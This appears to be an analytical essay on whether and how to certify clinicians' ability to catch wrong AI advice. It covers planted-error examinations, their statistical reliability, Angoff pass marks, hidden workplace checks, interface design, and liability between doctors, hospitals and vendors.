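Suppose a candidate accepts 40% of wrong advice in the long run, and the rule is that a candidate may accept at most a quarter of the planted errors. This candidate should fail. With four planted errors, the rule allows one acceptance, and the chance of accepting none or one is:

0.6⁴ + 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.13 + 0.35 = 0.48

So the examination would pass this candidate about half the time. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation. The table also shows how often a much safer candidate, who accepts 15% of wrong advice, would fail. The last column shows how long the examination would have to be if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases.

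| Planted errors | Acceptances allowed | 40% candidate passes | 15% candidate fails | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 48% | 11% | 40 |
| 12 | 3 | 23% | 9% | 120 |
| 40 | 10 | 4% | 3% | 400 |

At three minutes a case, 400 cases would take 20 hours. Even then, the examination can't be used to make fine distinctions between candidates, since one who accepts 30% of wrong advice would still pass about 31% of the time. The figures also depend on the errors being equally hard to spot and on candidates' responses to them being unrelated. If the examiner counts only cases in which the candidate's first answer was right, a candidate who is right 80% of the time would need 50 planted errors to produce 40 that count.

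Suppose a health system tested 1,000 clinicians, of whom 800 accept 15% of wrong advice and 200 accept 40%. With 12 planted errors, about 74 of the 800 would fail and about 45 of the 200 would pass. Nearly a third of the clinicians who failed would be from the safer group. Hashimoto and colleagues want certification to provide an "objective, binary confirmation of competence", but a pass or fail on a test this short isn't reliable enough to judge an individual clinician.

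Planting errors in a larger share of cases would shorten the examination. If 30% of the advice were wrong, an examination with 40 errors would need about 133 cases. But candidates would probably become more vigilant than they are at work, as in experiments with frequent errors.

Another way to save time is to stop early when the result is clear. After 12 planted errors spread over 120 cases, an examiner could pass anyone who had accepted at most one and fail anyone who had accepted six or more. About 44% of candidates who accept errors at a rate of 15% would pass at this stage, compared with 2% of those with a rate of 40%. About a third of the 40% group would fail, along with roughly one in 200 of the 15% group. The remaining candidates, more than half of the total, would have to continue to the longer examination.

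The cases must also be varied. Cook and Hatala note a recurrent finding in medical assessment that performance on one task does not predict performance on another. Suppose an examination spreads 40 errors evenly over five areas of medicine. A doctor who accepts 10% of wrong advice in four areas and 70% in the fifth would accept about nine errors in total and would usually pass, so the certificate would be misleading about the fifth area, where the doctor is dangerous. Examiners could certify people for one area at a time, but each area would then need its own long examination.

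### From the examination room to routine work

Candidates who know that an examination contains planted errors will look for them, which makes a pass hard to interpret. A fail is more informative, because someone who misses obvious errors while looking for them is unlikely to do better on a busy shift. A test might therefore identify some unsafe users even if it can't show that the rest are safe. It would be easier to justify using such a test to decide who needs extra supervision or teaching than using it to award certificates.

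A certificate would need evidence that test scores predict what people do at work, which is difficult to show even for more visible skills. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* (2026) examines a test of setting up and docking a surgical robot, in which examiners watch the candidate use a working robot and record whether each step happened. The paper finds good support for the scoring and partial support for the link with practice, and concludes that the evidence justifies using the test for teaching but not yet for accreditation. Automation bias is harder to observe than docking a robot, because a clinician who accepts wrong advice without thinking looks much the same as one who has checked it carelessly.

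Testing doctors over a longer period would make it harder for them to stay constantly vigilant. A doctor could answer eight short cases a week for 50 weeks, taking about 24 minutes a week, and reach 400 cases with 40 errors among them. By comparison, the European Union requires airline pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026). But doctors who answered the cases at home could ask a colleague or another chatbot, and answers would circulate unless the examiners kept writing new cases. The score would also be an average over a whole year, during which the doctor might have become more or less careful.

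Hidden checks in routine work would come closest to measuring normal behaviour. In screening or radiology, a hospital could slip old cases with known outcomes into a reader's list, some with wrong AI advice attached, and reveal them as tests straight afterwards. Ong and colleagues report that Britain's diabetic eye screening programme regularly measures how well its human graders perform, which is a partial precedent. The checks would take readers' time away from real patients, and there is a risk that a test result ends up in someone's record. Readers who know about the scheme might also dismiss a strange but real case as a test.

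Hidden checks would be much harder to justify in a clinic where the patient is in the room. The hospital would have to give a doctor false advice about a real person and rely on another safeguard to stop any harm. Ong and colleagues instead suggest unannounced breaks from AI and regular work without it. Working without AI is safer than hidden checks and would provide an unaided baseline, but it can't show whether the doctor follows wrong advice. They also suggest simulating AI failures and monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI. Ong and colleagues base their proposals on aviation and have no data on how well they would work in medicine.

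The test would also need evidence that it is fair. Two clinicians who handle AI advice equally well at work should have about the same chance of passing, whatever their first language, age or specialty. A timed examination with long chatbot answers might disadvantage someone who reads English slowly but would take the necessary time at work. A specialist who sees few of the conditions in the examination might accept wrong advice there but almost never do so in their own clinic. A difference in pass rates wouldn't prove that the test was unfair, because one group might really be more prone to over-reliance. Examiners would need enough workplace data on each group to compare its scores with its behaviour at work.

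### Setting the pass mark

Many medical examinations, including Step 1 of the US licensing examination, set their pass marks with the Angoff method, according to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*. Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023) describe the method in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*. For each question, each judge estimates the chance that a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass, would answer correctly. Judges who find this difficult imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would succeed. The examiners average the judges' estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

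For each planted error, the judges would estimate how many of 100 borderline clinicians would reject the wrong advice. If three judges answered 65, 75 and 85, the average would be 75 out of 100, or 0.75. If the averages for 12 planted errors added up to 9, candidates would have to reject at least nine of the errors, so they could accept no more than three. The calculation above uses this rule.

Judges can disagree widely, however. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, asked ten teachers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates to rate 120 questions after two hours of training. The most lenient teacher's ratings implied a pass mark of 59% and the strictest teacher's 81%. Applied to an examination with 12 planted errors, those two standards would have very different results:

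| Pass mark | Acceptances allowed | 40% candidate passes | 15% candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 4 | 44% | 2% |
| 81% | 2 | 8% | 26% |

Averaging over more judges makes the pass mark more stable. Kassab and colleagues estimate that the ratings' reliability would rise from 0.53 with four judges to 0.85 with 20. Short examinations need more judges. The simulation study *Insights into the Angoff method* recommends about 30 judges for an examination with 10 items and at least 20 for one with 15 or more.

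More judges wouldn't help if they all shared the same misconception. Tavakol and colleagues describe evidence that judges expect too much of candidates on hard questions and too little on easy ones, and some critics consider the whole method fundamentally flawed. Its defenders reply that no other method is as practical and well researched. Planted errors add another difficulty, because few judges have seen how a borderline user of AI behaves. Judges who know which advice is wrong may also find the error obvious and set the standard too high. Trying the cases on clinicians first would give the judges some evidence to work from.

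Kassab and colleagues then lowered the pass mark to allow for measurement error, by one standard error of measurement:

15.0 × √(1 − 0.91) = 4.5 percentage points

Lowering the pass mark this way protects candidates who are good enough but have an unlucky day. An examiner certifying the safe use of AI might instead raise the mark by the same amount to protect patients, but would then fail more safe clinicians. Whether it is worse to pass an unsafe clinician or to fail a safe one is a matter of judgement that no calculation can settle.

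The Angoff method also doesn't show whether a given level of over-reliance is harmful. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases unaided, makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, and corrects 60% of those mistakes when the AI is right. In 1,000 cases, the gains and losses from using the AI would be as follows:

| AI's error rate | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost, if the doctor gives up 40% | Right answers lost, if the doctor gives up 25% |
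|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 32 | 20 |
| 30% | 84 | 96 | 60 |

With the better AI, even the doctor who gives up 40% of right answers is far more accurate with the tool than without it. With the worse AI, this doctor would do better alone, while one who gives up 25% would still benefit. A 25% limit could therefore be sensible for the worse AI but needlessly strict for the better one. A tool whose rare errors are deadly, however, might need a stricter limit than accuracy alone suggests.

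A test with a well-chosen pass mark may still do no good. Raymond and colleagues recommend treating whether it does as a separate question, because researchers can answer it only once the test is in use. Cook and Hatala make a comparison with a blood test for prostate cancer. That test is reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but many experts no longer recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treatment. An AI certificate could similarly do harm if good clinicians failed and lost a useful tool, or if those who passed stopped checking the AI's output because they were certified.

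### Whether to test the people or change the system

Tools change faster than examinations. Patil and colleagues advise medical schools to record the date, model and settings whenever they use AI in teaching, because a check on one version may not apply to the next. It would help if certificates expired and test cases used errors that current tools have actually made. A test full of AI answers with invented references might have been useful in 2023, but it would poorly predict how doctors handle a model whose mistakes are rare and well argued.

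Hashimoto and colleagues suggest certifying people separately for each tool. This would ensure that the errors in the test were relevant, but clinicians would have to review many more cases. If a hospital had ten tools, each wrong in 10% of cases, every clinician would need to review 400 cases per tool, or 4,000 in total, for the test to include 40 errors from each. A general certificate is more practical and would last longer, but it depends on the untested assumption that people who handle one tool well also handle others well.

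Choosing the right tool may matter more than using it skilfully. In *AI Competency*, Tsuei (2026) starts from a study in which better instructions improved the performance of language models, but improved more advanced models less. Tsuei suggests a hierarchy of competencies that rises from understanding how AI works, to using it well, to choosing a suitable tool for the clinical situation. The article is an editorial and has no data on whether doctors who choose well get better results.

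Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases and a clinician accepts 40% of that wrong advice. The clinician then accepts 40 errors. Halving the clinician's acceptance rate would reduce this to 20, and so would switching to a tool that is wrong half as often. Switching tools would also halve the accepted errors of every other clinician in the hospital, as long as the better tool didn't make them less watchful.

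But a doctor can't choose well without knowing how each tool performs with different patients and in different specialties. Tsuei explains that this information is often missing, and entire columns are sometimes blank in the US Food and Drug Administration's database. Doctors could press companies to publish it, although Tsuei concedes that doctors have complained about electronic records since 2004 without getting them fixed. In many hospitals the individual doctor doesn't choose the tool, so it makes more sense to expect this competence from whoever buys it.

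Clinicians still have to recognise when an approved tool doesn't suit the patient in front of them. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a certified clinician who uses a tool developed for Crohn's disease on a patient with ulcerative colitis, a closely related condition. An examiner could easily write a case to test this. But Hashimoto and colleagues would also require developers to build in limits that prevent such use, which would protect patients even if a clinician passed the test and later forgot the restriction.

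Better interfaces could also protect patients more than certificates in other situations. The 1,000 imaginary clinicians accept wrong advice 20% of the time on average. If the hospital allowed only those who passed the examination with 12 planted errors to use AI, the average among users would fall to about 16.5%, and 229 clinicians would lose access. An interface that reduced everyone's acceptance by a quarter would lower the average to 15% without excluding anyone. It is uncertain whether any interface can do that reliably, but the warning lights in the nudge trial by Qazi and colleagues did improve physicians' scores.

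Interfaces can also fail, for example by showing a reassuring signal on a wrong answer, so clinicians would still need some ability to catch errors. The only way to find out whether an interface works is to test it on people. A set of cases too small to judge one doctor can be large enough to test an interface, because researchers can combine the answers of hundreds of clinicians. If 200 clinicians each see four planted errors, researchers have 800 responses for comparing two designs.

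Perhaps the most serious objection is that certificates would shift blame from vendors and hospitals to individuals. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a framework in which effective oversight of AI requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the ability to intervene. An exam can test a clinician's knowledge, but the other three depend mostly on the employer. A doctor who catches every planted error in a quiet exam may miss a real one when given two minutes per patient.

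Patient Safety Learning cites a finding that more than 70% of English National Health Service trusts lack documented safety assurance for the AI tools they use, while their clinicians remain personally accountable for decisions made with those tools. Vendors' contracts with hospitals may also disclaim liability. If a certified doctor missed an AI error and an accident followed, hospitals and vendors could also argue that the doctor had proved able to catch such errors. Under the proposal by Hashimoto and colleagues, a surgeon who failed to obtain a certificate and didn't tell the patient could breach informed consent even if the operation met the usual standard of care.

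Clinicians already carry much of the blame for missed AI errors, and without a test they cannot show that a task was unreasonable. If a test showed that most competent doctors miss a particular kind of error under realistic conditions, a doctor who missed it in practice would have a better defence, and the hospital would have a reason to change the tool. For that to work, examining bodies would have to publish how often candidates miss each kind of error. A certification scheme could also bind employers. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a legal and ethical review, argues that institutions share responsibility for training, credentialing and technical support. A regulator could apply that principle by making a certificate valid only in hospitals that monitor their tools and give clinicians enough time to check the output.
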